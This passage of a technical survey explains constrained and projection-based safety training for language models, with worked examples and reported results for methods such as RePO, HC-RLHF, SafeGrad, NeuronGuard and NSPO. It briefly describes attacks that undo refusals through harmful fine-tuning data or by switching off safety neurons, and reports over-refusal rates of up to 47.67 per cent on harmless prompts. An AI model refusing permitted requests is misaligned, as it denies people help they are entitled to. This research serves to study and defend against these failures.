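One stronger constraint applies the limit to each prompt separately:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[c(x,y)] \le b \quad \text{for every prompt } x.$$

A harmless answer about cooking can then no longer offset a harmful one about weapons. The policy with three refusals and one set of dangerous instructions still passes, however, because all four responses answer the same prompt. To rule it out, the limit has to apply to each response:

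$$c(x,y) \le b \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and every response } y \text{ that the policy can give.}$$

A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so in practice training can only make violations rare.

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), the method of Peng and colleagues, sets the limit at 0 and removes the negative costs before averaging:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(c(x,y),0)\right] = 0.$$

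In the two-prompt example, the costs become 0 and 5, which average 2.5. Safe responses can no longer compensate for unsafe ones. CS-RLHF instead averages the costs before removing the negative part, so it would not penalise this policy.

RePO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r - \lambda\max(c,0)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

and updates the weight by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \min\left(\lambda + \alpha\,\overline{\max(c,0)},\ \lambda_{\max}\right),$$

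where the bar denotes the batch average. This weight never falls. It isn't a true Lagrange multiplier, because Slater's condition fails: no policy can bring the average of $\max(c,0)$ below zero. The proof that RePO enforces the per-response limit lets $\lambda$ grow without bound. The experiments capped it at 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for Llama 3.2-3B. At the cap, a harmful response that is helpful enough can still win.

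The training program uses cost to separate the safe responses in each batch from the unsafe ones. Safe responses receive only their helpfulness advantage $A^r$, while unsafe ones receive $(A^r - \lambda A^c)/(1+\lambda)$, where $A^c$ is the cost advantage. The program can't just set negative values of $A^c$ to zero, because $A^c$ is also negative for a harmful response whose cost is lower than expected.

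This shortcut differs from the objective in one respect. If a refusal is less helpful than expected, training makes it less likely, even when the policy's usual answer to that prompt is harmful. The objective as written would give the refusal credit for avoiding the penalty.

Peng and colleagues measured safety with the cost model used in training and, mostly on different prompts, with GPT-4o as a judge:

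| Model | Method | Average cost | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Before training | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Before training | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

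The Safe RLHF version of Llama clearly shows compensation. Its average cost is almost 7 points below the limit, but nearly a quarter of its responses are unsafe. RePO also slightly raised both models' helpfulness scores, while Safe RLHF lowered them.

The compared models differed in more than the rectified cost, although Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of that cost alone. For Alpaca-7B, they compared RePO with a Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had already released. For Llama, they trained both models but gave RePO a policy learning rate two and a half times as high.

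### A limit that holds with stated confidence

A developer can only estimate the average cost from a sample, so a policy may appear to meet the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with HC-RLHF, which requires

$$\Pr\left(\mathbb{E}[c] \le \tau\right) \ge 1-\delta.$$

Here $\tau$ is the threshold and $\delta$ is the highest acceptable probability that the procedure returns a model over the limit. The constraint still applies only to the average, so the policy with three refusals and one set of dangerous instructions could pass with high confidence.

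The procedure begins by splitting the prompts into a training set and a safety set. In one experiment, these contained 72,000 and 4,000 prompts.

Next, it trains a candidate model on the first set under a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

$$\bar c + K S \le \tau, \qquad K = 4\,\frac{t_{B}}{\sqrt{B}} + 2\,\frac{t_{n}}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here $\bar c$ and $S$ are the mean and standard deviation of the sampled costs, $B$ is the batch size and $n$ is the size of the safety set. The values $t_B$ and $t_n$ come from Student's t distribution and are about 1.28 for large samples when $\delta = 0.1$. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment to allow for the many policy versions evaluated in training, some of which will look safe by chance. With a batch of 128, a safety set of 4,000 and a standard deviation of 10, the candidate's average cost has to be about 5 points below the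 threshold.

The standard deviation term also reduces the incentive to offset harmful responses with extremely cautious ones, because unusually low costs increase $S$ just as unusually high ones do. With these numbers, once a response's cost is about two standard deviations below the average, making the response even safer lowers its training reward.

Finally, the candidate answers the prompts in the safety set. The program calculates an upper bound on its true average cost,

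$$U = \bar c_{\text{test}} + t_n\,\frac{S_{\text{test}}}{\sqrt{n}},$$

and returns the model only if $U \le \tau$. With the same standard deviation of 10, the second term is about 0.2. At a threshold of 0, a candidate with a test average of −0.5 passes and one with −0.1 fails. After a failure, the program returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model, which the proof counts as a safe outcome. The developer can then fall back on the original model. Training new candidates until one passes the same test would invalidate the stated confidence, since each attempt gives an unsafe model another chance to pass by luck.

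Chittepu and colleagues applied HC-RLHF to Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B at 90 per cent confidence ($\delta = 0.1$). They measured the failure rate on the smallest model in 30 trials, each with 1,000 resampled training prompts. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, and none exceeded the limit on a larger held-out set. If the true failure rate were 10 per cent, 30 trials without a failure would happen only about 4 per cent of the time. The result supports the guarantee, but no trial showed the test rejecting an unsafe candidate.

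The Llama experiment had one trial at each of five thresholds: 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4o-mini also compared responses from the two methods' Llama models on 100 prompts. It judged HC-RLHF's response less harmful on 46 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 29, and HC-RLHF's more helpful on 55 and Safe RLHF's on 30.

Much of the safety gain may come from the larger margin in training. In the calculation above, the training target is 5 points below the threshold, while the test requires a margin of only 0.2. Safe RLHF with a lower threshold might achieve the same margin, but the paper doesn't compare the two methods at equal margins.

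HC-RLHF's threshold is also harder to interpret than Safe RLHF's. HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons, without safety labels, so a score of 0 may not separate safe responses from unsafe ones.

### A limit on the whole distribution of costs

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare all of a policy's costs with those of a reference policy. Their method is Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance, or RAD. Let $Q_\pi(q)$ be the cost at quantile $q$, so that $Q_\pi(0.9)$ is the cost that 90 per cent of responses do not exceed. First-order stochastic dominance requires

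$$Q_\pi(q) \le Q_{\text{ref}}(q) \quad \text{for every } q \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The new policy's cost must be no higher than the reference policy's at every quantile, from its best responses to its worst.

Suppose the reference policy's costs are −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the new policy's are −10, −6, 2 and 4. The average falls from 0 to −2.5, so the new policy would satisfy a limit on average cost. It fails a dominance constraint because the two highest costs have gone up.

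Dominance still doesn't protect each prompt, because it compares costs pooled across all prompts. If the reference costs are 5 on one prompt and −5 on another, and the new costs are −6 and 4, then the new distribution has a lower cost at every quantile, even though the response to the second prompt has gone from safe to harmful.

RAD doesn't enforce full dominance in training. It uses the condition

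$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\left(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q),\,0\right)dq \ge \kappa,$$

where $w$ sets the importance of each quantile and $\kappa$ is the required improvement. The integral counts improvements and ignores deteriorations. With equal weights, the policy in the four-cost example scores $(8+5+0+0)/4 = 3.25$ and passes at $\kappa = 3$, even though it violates dominance.

The equal-weight version is looser than an average limit. Its score equals the fall in average cost plus the deterioration it ignores. Any policy that lowers the average by $\kappa$ will pass, and so will some that lower it by less, such as this one. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only when the deterioration disappears, which they say typically happens near the end of training.

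The condition is more useful if it puts more weight on the highest costs. One option, conditional value at risk (CVaR), counts only the tenth of responses with the highest costs. If only the worst response in the four-cost example counted, the policy would score 0 and fail.

To train with this condition, the program estimates the cost quantiles from a batch of responses. It then uses optimal transport, which measures how far one distribution is from another, to calculate how much lowering each quantile would help. A response receives credit for every quantile it does not exceed, and a learned multiplier sets the size of the credit.

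The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B with $\kappa = 10$. The reference policy's average cost was about 0, so Chittepu and colleagues gave Safe RLHF a matching threshold of −10. They trained each version three times and measured helpfulness with the reward model. They also used GPT-4o-mini to compare harmlessness on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts that ask for harmful content.

| Version | Safe according to cost model | Helpfulness compared with Safe RLHF | HarmBench wins and losses against Safe RLHF |
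|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | Similar | 38.0% and 39.8% |
| RAD, weight around the 90th percentile | 88% | Lower | 39.6% and 31.8% |
| RAD, costliest tenth (CVaR) | 97% | Lower | 28.6% and 24.9% |
| RAD, linearly rising weights | 94% | Lower | 34.2% and 28.9% |
| RAD, exponentially rising weights | 96% | Similar | 28.0% and 19.9% |

With equal weights, RAD was no safer than Safe RLHF, which fits the looser condition. CVaR gave the highest share of safe responses but reduced helpfulness. It had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost in the tail, so a developer who compared only average costs would have chosen Safe RLHF. Exponentially rising weights improved safety without a clear loss of helpfulness. The differences on HarmBench are less certain, since several win rates varied by 6 to 10 percentage points across the three runs.

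### What the guarantees apply to

All of these constraints limit the cost model's scores on a particular distribution of prompts. Suppose a policy's average cost is −6 on ordinary prompts and 4 on jailbreaks. If jailbreaks make up 10 per cent of the test prompts, the overall average is −5. If they make up 70 per cent after release, the average rises to 1, although the policy has not changed. A limit that held for every response would still hold if the mix changed this way, but it might not hold for new kinds of prompt.

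The proof for HC-RLHF assumes that the prompts users send come from the same distribution as the test prompts. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use a small set of prompts to calculate one multiplier, then use it to score a fixed model's possible responses. They warn that this calibration may also be sensitive to differences between those prompts and the ones users send.

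Even on the right prompts, a guarantee about the score covers actual harm only as far as the cost model recognises it.

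## How does projection keep one objective from undoing another?

Before the training program updates the model, projection replaces the planned update with the nearest one that satisfies the constraint. A multiplier, by contrast, responds to a violation only after it has happened.

### A reward step and a correction

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) brought constraints of this kind to neural network policies in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO), which they tested on simulated robots. Near the current parameters, CPO treats the reward and the cost as straight lines. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the parameters, $g$ the gradient of the reward and $a$ the gradient of the cost. Let $c$ be the current average cost minus its limit, so that a negative $c$ means there is room to spare. Each update solves

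$$\max_\Delta\ g\cdot\Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + a\cdot\Delta \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H \Delta \le \delta.$$

With the matrix $H$, the second condition approximately caps the KL divergence between the old policy and the new one. If no change meets both conditions, CPO uses that step only to reduce the cost.

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (PCPO; Yang, Rosca and colleagues, 2020) splits each update into two steps. It first takes the best reward step within the KL cap, ignoring the cost. It then moves to the nearest point where the estimated cost is within the limit, measured either by the distance between parameters or by the KL divergence between policies.

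### The half-space formula

The changes that satisfy $c + a\cdot\Delta \le 0$ form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. Finding the nearest point in a half-space takes only a few lines of algebra.

Suppose the policy is exactly at its limit. Let $t$ be the gradient that improves the task and $s$ the gradient that improves safety. The program looks for the update $u$ that is closest to $t$ and doesn't reduce safety:

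$$\min_u\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|u-t\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad s\cdot u \ge 0.$$

If $s\cdot t$ is zero or positive, the gradients don't conflict and $u = t$. Otherwise the nearest permitted point lies on the boundary, and the shortest route to it runs along $s$. The answer must then have the form $u = t + \mu s$. Setting $s\cdot u = 0$ gives $\mu = -(s\cdot t)/\|s\|^2$. One formula covers both cases:

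$$u = t - \frac{\min(0,\ s\cdot t)}{\|s\|^2}\,s.$$

If the task gradient is $(3, 1)$ and the safety gradient is $(-1, 1)$, their dot product is $-3 + 1 = -2$, so a small step along the task gradient would make the model less safe. The squared length of the safety gradient is 2, which gives $\mu = 1$ and $u = (3,1) + (-1,1) = (2, 2)$. Because $u$ is orthogonal to the safety gradient, a small step along it leaves safety unchanged. The step still improves the task by 8 per unit of step size, compared with 10 before the projection.

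Most programs train on both objectives and add the two gradients. Without projection, the sum here is also $(2, 2)$, and safety does not change because the task gradient cancels the safety gradient's effect on it. If the program projects the task gradient first, the sum becomes $(2,2) + (-1,1) = (1, 3)$. Safety then improves by 2 per unit of step size, and progress on the task falls from 8 to 6.

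Projection is therefore closer to a weighted sum than it looks. If the safety gradient has a weight of $\rho$, the combined update is

$$u + \rho s = t + (\rho + \mu)\,s.$$

For a single step, projecting the task gradient has the same effect as raising the safety weight by $\mu$, in this case from 1 to 2. The number $\mu$ is a Lagrange multiplier for the small problem above. The program calculates it from scratch at every update, whereas the multipliers in Safe RLHF build up over many updates.

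PCPO also takes account of how far the policy is from its limit. Suppose the reward step is $(3, 1)$ and the cost gradient is $(1, -1)$, so that the step would raise the cost by 2. With ordinary distance, the correction depends on where the cost started:

| Cost before the step | Step after projection | Estimated cost after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 below the limit | (3, 1) | 1 below the limit |
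| 1 below the limit | (2.5, 1.5) | At the limit |
| At the limit | (2, 2) | At the limit |
| 1 above the limit | (1.5, 2.5) | At the limit |

The language model methods that follow have no such limit. They treat the policy as if it were always in the third row and require only that the protected objective not get worse. A model well within a limit therefore can't use the spare margin, and projection alone won't bring an unsafe model back within a limit. These methods also don't use the matrix $H$, which has a row and a column for every parameter. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes the older constrained methods as too computationally demanding for language models, where gradients take a lot of compute and there are so many possible actions.

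### Protecting safety while the model learns a task

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples. If a few of those examples show harmful answers, training on them can make the model stop refusing harmful requests. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the half-space formula to this problem. At each step, it compares the gradient from the customer's data with a safety gradient from a small set of trusted examples, and projects the customer's gradient if the two conflict.

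SafeGrad uses supervised losses, not rewards. The task loss trains the model to reproduce the customer's answers. The safety loss is the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the current model's on the trusted prompts, so it penalises any drift in how the model handles harmful requests.

Yi and colleagues measured the conflict with cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity was 0.02 when the customer's data contained no harmful examples, −0.05 when a quarter were harmful and −0.16 when all were. These values are close to zero, so even at −0.16 projection shortens the task gradient by only about 1 per cent.

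Such a small correction can still matter if the task gradient is much longer than the safety gradient. The extra weight $\mu$ is minus the cosine times the ratio of the task gradient's length to the safety gradient's. With a cosine of −0.05 and a task gradient 20 times as long, $\mu$ is 1, so an unprojected task gradient would cancel a safety gradient with a weight of 1. A large difference in length may be common in SafeGrad, because its safety loss starts at zero, when the current and original models are identical, and the safety gradient is probably short while they remain similar.

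In the main experiment, Gemma-3-4B learned to classify the sentiment of sentences from 1,000 examples, 5 to 25 per cent of which the researchers replaced with harmful ones. The defences that needed trusted examples had 100 of them. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, then judged the model's responses to 1,000 harmful prompts:

| Method | Harmful responses, 5% harmful data | Harmful responses, 25% harmful data | Average task accuracy |
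|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9% | 53.8% | 94.29% |
| Lisa (alternates between task and safety data) | 13.1% | 44.5% | 94.08% |
| SafeInstr (mixes safety examples into the task data) | 3.1% | 37.5% | 94.22% |
| BESA (ties refusals to a secret trigger) | 5.0% | 22.5% | 93.58% |
| PTST (adds a safety prompt only after training) | 3.7% | 19.7% | 93.39% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 4.2% | 93.71% |

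SafeGrad's advantage is largest where the conflict is worst, as the theory predicts. SafeGrad also did better on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and averaged 4.24 per cent harmful responses across the three models, compared with 12.59 per cent for PTST.

It is less clear how much of this comes from projection. With 20 per cent harmful data, SafeGrad produced 4.4 per cent harmful responses with the KL loss and 11.7 per cent when it trained on written refusals, so the choice of loss accounts for part of the gain. Yi and colleagues don't report a run with the KL loss and no projection. When they varied the safety weight $\rho$ from 0.5 to 100, harmful responses fell from 4.40 to 3.40 per cent at best, while accuracy fell from 93.92 to 92.78 per cent. At a weight of 100, the KL loss probably outweighs anything projection adds, so it might do almost as well by itself. The KL version used nearly four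 times as much GPU memory and time as ordinary fine-tuning.

*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness. Much of a model's ability to recognise harmful requests is concentrated in a small share of its neurons, which an attacker with access to the weights can switch off. NeuronGuard finds these neurons with simple classifiers, sets the top 5 per cent in each layer to zero during training and teaches the model to refuse without them. The model learns an ordinary task at the same time, and the training again uses supervised losses.

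When the task and safety gradients conflict, NeuronGuard picks one at random and projects it, leaving the other as it is. Gao and colleagues state that both objectives then always make progress without opposing each other, but the example above contradicts this. If the program projects the task gradient, the update is $(1, 3)$ and both objectives improve. If it projects the safety gradient instead, that gradient becomes

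$$(-1,1) + \tfrac{2}{10}(3,1) = (-0.4,\ 1.2),$$

and the combined update is $(2.6, 2.2)$. The task now improves by 10 per unit of step size, but safety falls by 0.4, because the untouched task gradient still points away from safety. Averaged over the two choices, safety improves by 0.8, so the method can work over many steps without protecting safety at each one.

NeuroStrike, an attack that disables safety neurons, succeeded on Llama-3.1-8B 89 per cent of the time with no defence, 22 per cent with the best earlier defence and 4 per cent with NeuronGuard. With NeuronGuard, none of five kinds of jailbreak prompt succeeded more than 1 per cent of the time on any of three models. These figures are for models fine-tuned on sentiment classification, where accuracy dropped by 1 to 3 percentage points. On a mathematics task, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 65 to 58 per cent.

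Most of the protection against NeuroStrike probably comes from training with disabled neurons. When Gao and colleagues chose those neurons once at the start instead of updating the choice, the attack's success rate rose from 4 to 29 per cent, with the projection unchanged. They also tested one version without projection and another that projected both gradients at once. They report that removing any component of the method either made attacks more successful or lowered task accuracy.

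### Protecting general ability during safety training

Conversely, training a model to refuse harmful requests may make it worse at mathematics, coding or following instructions, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax. To prevent this, the program has to project the safety gradient to protect whatever supports the model's other skills.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, do this with a method called OGPSA. They represent general ability by two reference gradients, one from a small set of helpful answers and one from a set that tests truthfulness. Each safety update must be orthogonal to both. If $U$ is a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the reference gradients, the projected safety gradient is

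$$\tilde s = s - U(U^\top s).$$

OGPSA is stricter than the half-space formula because it blocks updates that would improve the reference skill as well as those that would harm it. Suppose the safety gradient is $(2, 1)$ and the only reference gradient is $(1, 0)$. Their dot product is positive, so the half-space formula leaves the safety gradient unchanged, while OGPSA reduces it to $(0, 1)$.

OGPSA works with supervised losses and with DPO, which learns from comparisons, but its experiments don't include reinforcement learning on rewards. Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 safety examples. They compared OGPSA with plain training, with averaging the old and new models' weights, with training a small set of added weights, and with mixing in 10,000 general examples.

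Without projection, supervised training followed by DPO raised Llama's score on StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to harmful requests, from 56.59 to 99.87, but lowered its instruction-following score from 67.28 to 43.25. With OGPSA, the scores were 94.48 and 57.67, so projection recovered more than half of the lost instruction-following ability but gave up some of the safety gain. OGPSA did better on both measures with DPO alone on Qwen, where StrongREJECT rose from 63.60 to 72.64 and the instruction-following score barely changed.

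The headline figure for OGPSA exaggerates the improvement. Sun, Zhang and colleagues report that it increased Llama's average gain over the original model from 19.74 to 32.98 per cent. That average matches the mean of the relative changes on ten benchmarks, which gives great weight to tests with low starting scores. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, the original model scored 1.90, the plainly trained one 0.28 and the OGPSA one 3.28. The three-point difference between the two trained models adds about 16 percentage points to the average gain, more than the whole reported improvement. Sun, Zhang and colleagues themselves advise readers to consult the individual scores.

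The reference gradients also go out of date as the model changes. After DPO, Qwen scored 1.50 on SimpleQA when the program calculated them only once and 3.35 when it recalculated them every five steps. The score also depends on which examples the gradients come from. With the helpfulness gradient alone, it reached only 1.94.

Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization (NSPO), the method of Niu and colleagues, protects the signals inside the network instead of a loss. A layer multiplies its input $k$ by a matrix of weights $W$. If training changes the weights by $D$ and $Dk = 0$, then

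$$(W + D)k = Wk,$$

and the layer treats that input exactly as before. Suppose a layer has two weights, general tasks produce the input $(1, 1)$, and the safety gradient is $(3, 1)$. Removing the part that affects this input leaves $(1, -1)$. The output for $(1, 1)$ doesn't change, but the output for a different input, such as $(2, 0)$, still can.

To find the directions that general tasks don't use, Niu and colleagues run 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code through the original model and record the inputs to each layer in a matrix $K$. They then calculate the eigenvectors of $KK^\top$, which are perpendicular directions in the layer's input space, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the examples use it. Few directions are completely unused, so they keep every direction with an eigenvalue of at most 0.0005 and project the safety gradient onto the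 directions they kept.

NSPO trains with GRPO on a reward from a safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, and has no KL penalty. Niu and colleagues tested it on two models that already had safety training and compared it with eight other methods. On Qwen2.5-7B, the share of HarmBench prompts that produced harmful answers fell from 13.83 to 0.50 per cent, while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, went from 81.65 to 81.96 per cent. W-DOOR, one of the other methods, reached 0.51 per cent on HarmBench, but its GSM8K accuracy dropped to 57.85 per cent. On Llama-3-8B, NSPO lowered the score for following instructions from 96.15 to 93.23.

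Safe RLHF did badly in the same comparison, raising Llama's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench from 7.50 to 41.34 per cent. This may be because a model with safety training starts well below the cost limit, so Safe RLHF can favour helpfulness. NSPO used only a safety reward, so no other reward competed with safety.

Niu and colleagues isolate the effect of the projection better than the other language model papers here. They trained the same models with the same reward in three ways. GRPO without a KL penalty made the models safe but damaged their general ability. Adding the penalty preserved that ability but made them much less safe, because it pulled them back towards the original model. NSPO, which uses the projection, did well on both. But Niu and colleagues set the KL coefficient to 0.1, two and a half times the value in *DeepSeekMath*, and a weaker penalty might have narrowed NSPO's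 advantage. A model can also earn a pure safety reward by refusing too much, and none of the seven general benchmarks checks for this with harmless questions that sound dangerous.

### Projection with several rewards

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this field's setting, in which one policy learns from several reward components at once. It uses GRPO to train reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. A grader model, GPT-4o, scores each response to a harmful prompt on whether the reasoning recognises the danger, whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content, whether the two agree, and whether the answer offers something useful. A second group of rewards covers reasoning tasks and is based on answer checks for mathematics and test runs for code.

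SAVeR² adds the four safety scores with equal weights and uses projection only between overall safety and overall reasoning. A higher usefulness score can therefore still offset harmful content in an answer. The program calculates a gradient for each group, applies the half-space formula to the safety gradient so that it no longer opposes the reasoning gradient, and then adds the two.

When the reasoning and safety gradients conflict severely, projection would leave little of the safety gradient, so SAVeR² also selects which reasoning examples to use. It scores each example by how strongly its gradient opposes the safety gradient and keeps those with the lowest scores. This preserves more of the safety gradient, but the projection no longer protects performance on the dropped examples, which safety training is most likely to harm.

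On the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the average safety score rose from 44.03 to 92.80, compared with 78.65 for GRPO with a single safety reward. The average for mathematics, coding and knowledge was 64.82, slightly below the original model's 65.50 and above GRPO's 61.75. The score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.76 to 33.73 per cent, although Sun, Liu and colleagues claim to have effectively eliminated the loss of reasoning ability.

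With the reasoning-preserving mechanism, the same model's score rose from 90.60 to 93.06 per cent on a mathematics test and from 32.53 to 33.73 per cent on LiveCodeBench. The LiveCodeBench percentages fit a test of 166 problems, so the gain would be two problems. The score on a test of safe reasoning also rose, from 68.66 to 78.01, even though projection can only remove parts of the safety gradient. Differences between runs may explain some of these changes, or the choice of reasoning examples may have helped.

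Projection also did not protect a skill that the reasoning gradient left out. The model with these safety scores refused 47.67 per cent of harmless prompts on three tests of excessive caution, compared with 4.67 per cent for the original model. Adding harmless prompts with their own rewards reduced the refusal rate to 22.33 per cent but also lowered the safety average on two benchmarks from 98.99 to 96.05.

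The five language model methods differ in what they protect and in what they learn from:

| Method | Gradient it projects | What it protects | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGrad | Customer's task | Safety | Supervised losses |
| NeuronGuard | Task or safety, at random | Whichever gradient it leaves unchanged | Supervised losses |
| OGPSA | Safety | Helpfulness and truthfulness | Supervised loss or DPO |
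| NSPO | Safety | Layer outputs on general examples | GRPO on a classifier's score |
| SAVeR² | Safety | Reasoning | GRPO on several rewards |

### Where the protection runs out

The half-space formula treats each objective as a straight line, which is accurate only for very small steps. A step that is orthogonal to the safety gradient can still reduce safety if the surface curves. For SAVeR², Sun, Liu and colleagues prove that the total loss of reasoning performance after $T$ steps is at most

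$$\frac{L}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\eta_i^2\|d_i\|^2,$$

where $L$ bounds the curvature, $\eta_i$ is the step size and $d_i$ the combined update. If $L$ and the length of each update are both 1, then 100 steps of size 0.1 could lose up to 0.5. Taking 200 steps of half the size covers the same distance and halves the bound to 0.25. NSPO is a partial exception. For an input that its projection fully covers, a layer's output stays the same for steps of any size, but other inputs have no such guarantee.

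The program also has to estimate the gradients from small batches. Suppose the true safety gradient is $(-1, 1)$, but one batch gives $(0, 1)$. The dot product of this estimate with the task gradient $(3, 1)$ is positive, so the program detects no conflict and applies the task gradient in full, which reduces safety by 2 per unit of step size. Such mistakes are more likely when the true cosine between the gradients is close to zero, as it was in the SafeGrad measurements.

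The optimiser can undo the projection too. SafeGrad trains with AdamW, which combines current and past gradients and scales each parameter's step separately. If AdamW halves the second component of the projected update $(2, 2)$, the result is $(2, 1)$, and safety falls by 1 per unit of step size even though the projection was correct.

When two gradients conflict strongly, projection removes most of the one it is applied to. It multiplies that gradient's length by $\sqrt{1-\cos^2\varphi}$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradients. In the example with $(3, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, the cosine is about −0.45, and 89 per cent of the length remains. This falls to 44 per cent at a cosine of −0.9, 14 per cent at −0.99, and zero when the gradients are opposite. If the program projects the task gradient and the only way to learn the task is to become less safe, the model stops learning it. This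 is useful when the task is harmful, but projecting the safety gradient can likewise prevent the model from becoming safe.

With more than two objectives, projecting one at a time may not work. Add a brevity gradient of $(1, -2)$ to the example. It doesn't conflict with the task gradient $(3, 1)$, since their product is 1. But after the program projects the task gradient against safety, the result, $(2, 2)$, does conflict with brevity. Projecting again gives

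$$(2,2) + \tfrac{2}{5}(1,-2) = (2.4,\ 1.2),$$

which reduces safety by 1.2 per unit of step size. If the program deals with brevity first, it finds no conflict, and the safety projection then gives $(2, 2)$, which makes responses longer. The order decides which constraint the update breaks. Solving for both constraints at once gives $(0, 0)$, because no direction in this two-parameter example helps the task without harming one of the others.

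A real model has billions of parameters and usually more room. OGPSA also avoids most of the dependence on order, because it removes everything in the space of the reference gradients at once. But each additional reference gradient takes away another direction that safety training could have used. Niu and colleagues saw a similar effect in NSPO when they increased the number of general examples from 500 to 2,000. The models kept more of their general ability but became less safe.

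### Projecting the responses themselves

All these methods project changes to parameters. A developer can also ask which distribution over responses is closest to the current one while staying within a cost limit. This version brings back the threshold. If $p$ is the current distribution and $b$ the limit, the problem is

$$\min_q\ \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_y q(y)\,c(y) \le b.$$

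The quantity to minimise is the KL divergence from $p$ to $q$. Adding a multiplier $\lambda$ for the limit and setting the derivative for each response to zero gives

$$\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} + \lambda c(y) = \text{constant}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{-\lambda c(y)}.$$

The projection multiplies each probability by a factor that shrinks as the cost grows, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. If $p$ already meets the limit, $\lambda$ is 0 and the probabilities stay the same.

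Suppose a policy gives three responses with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first two have a cost of 0, the third has a cost of 1, and the average cost may not exceed 0.05. The third response's probability must therefore drop to 0.05. The other two split the remaining 0.95 in their old ratio of 5 to 3, which gives about 0.594 and 0.356. The ratio of the third response's probability to the first's falls from 0.4 to about 0.084. The multiplier $\lambda$ scales this ratio by $e^{-\lambda}$, so $e^{-\lambda}$ is about 0.21 and $\lambda$ is about 1.56.

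The projection does not change the relative probabilities of the two harmless responses, which is what a developer would want from a constraint on harm. It is also exact and does not assume small steps. But a language model can produce too many texts to list them all and rescale their probabilities, so training has to use samples to move the policy towards the projected distribution.

*Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2026) presents training as a game between the policy and a target distribution. The target is the projection of the policy's current answers onto the set of distributions that meet the limits, and the policy learns to imitate it. The algorithm, SAFETY-GRPO, never calculates the target explicitly. It gives each response a reward of $-\lambda c$, updates the policy with GRPO and then adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ by the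 same rule as Lagrangian methods. Mohri and colleagues conclude that Lagrangian methods were already moving the policy toward the nearest safe distribution. In the example with three responses, direct projection gives the same policy as a multiplier that settles at 1.56.

The reward follows from the target less strictly than the paper suggests. The paper defines the reward as the logarithm of the target's probability, which would be $\log p - \lambda c$ plus a constant, but SAFETY-GRPO keeps only $-\lambda c$. Using that term alone does fit the paper's original problem, which measures distance from a fixed reference model, because with a KL penalty of weight 1 it leads to the reference distribution times $e^{-\lambda c}$.

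GRPO causes a more serious problem because it standardises the rewards within each group. If four responses have costs of 0, 0, 0 and 1, their rewards are 0, 0, 0 and $-\lambda$. The advantages are then about 0.58 for each harmless response and −1.73 for the harmful one, whether $\lambda$ is 1 or 10. With a single constraint, the multiplier therefore has almost no effect on the update, and raising it can't strengthen the constraint relative to the KL penalty. With several constraints, only the ratios between the multipliers matter.

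Mohri and colleagues don't report any experiments on SAFETY-GRPO, though one might have revealed this. Their language model tests cover a different use of the framework, training models to answer rephrased questions consistently. SAFETY-GRPO also scores only the final answer, so a model could satisfy the limit while writing out harmful details in its reasoning. Two of the rewards in SAVeR² are meant to prevent this.

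## What can a safety layer or shield do when the action is text?

A safety layer or a shield acts on what the policy is about to do, whereas projection changes what the model learns, so either can stay in place after training. Engineers developed both for robots and other machines, whose actions are numbers, such as speeds and forces, or moves from a short list. A language model's action can be a single token, a whole response or a call to an outside tool, and the methods suit some of these much better than others.

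### Moving an action to the nearest safe one

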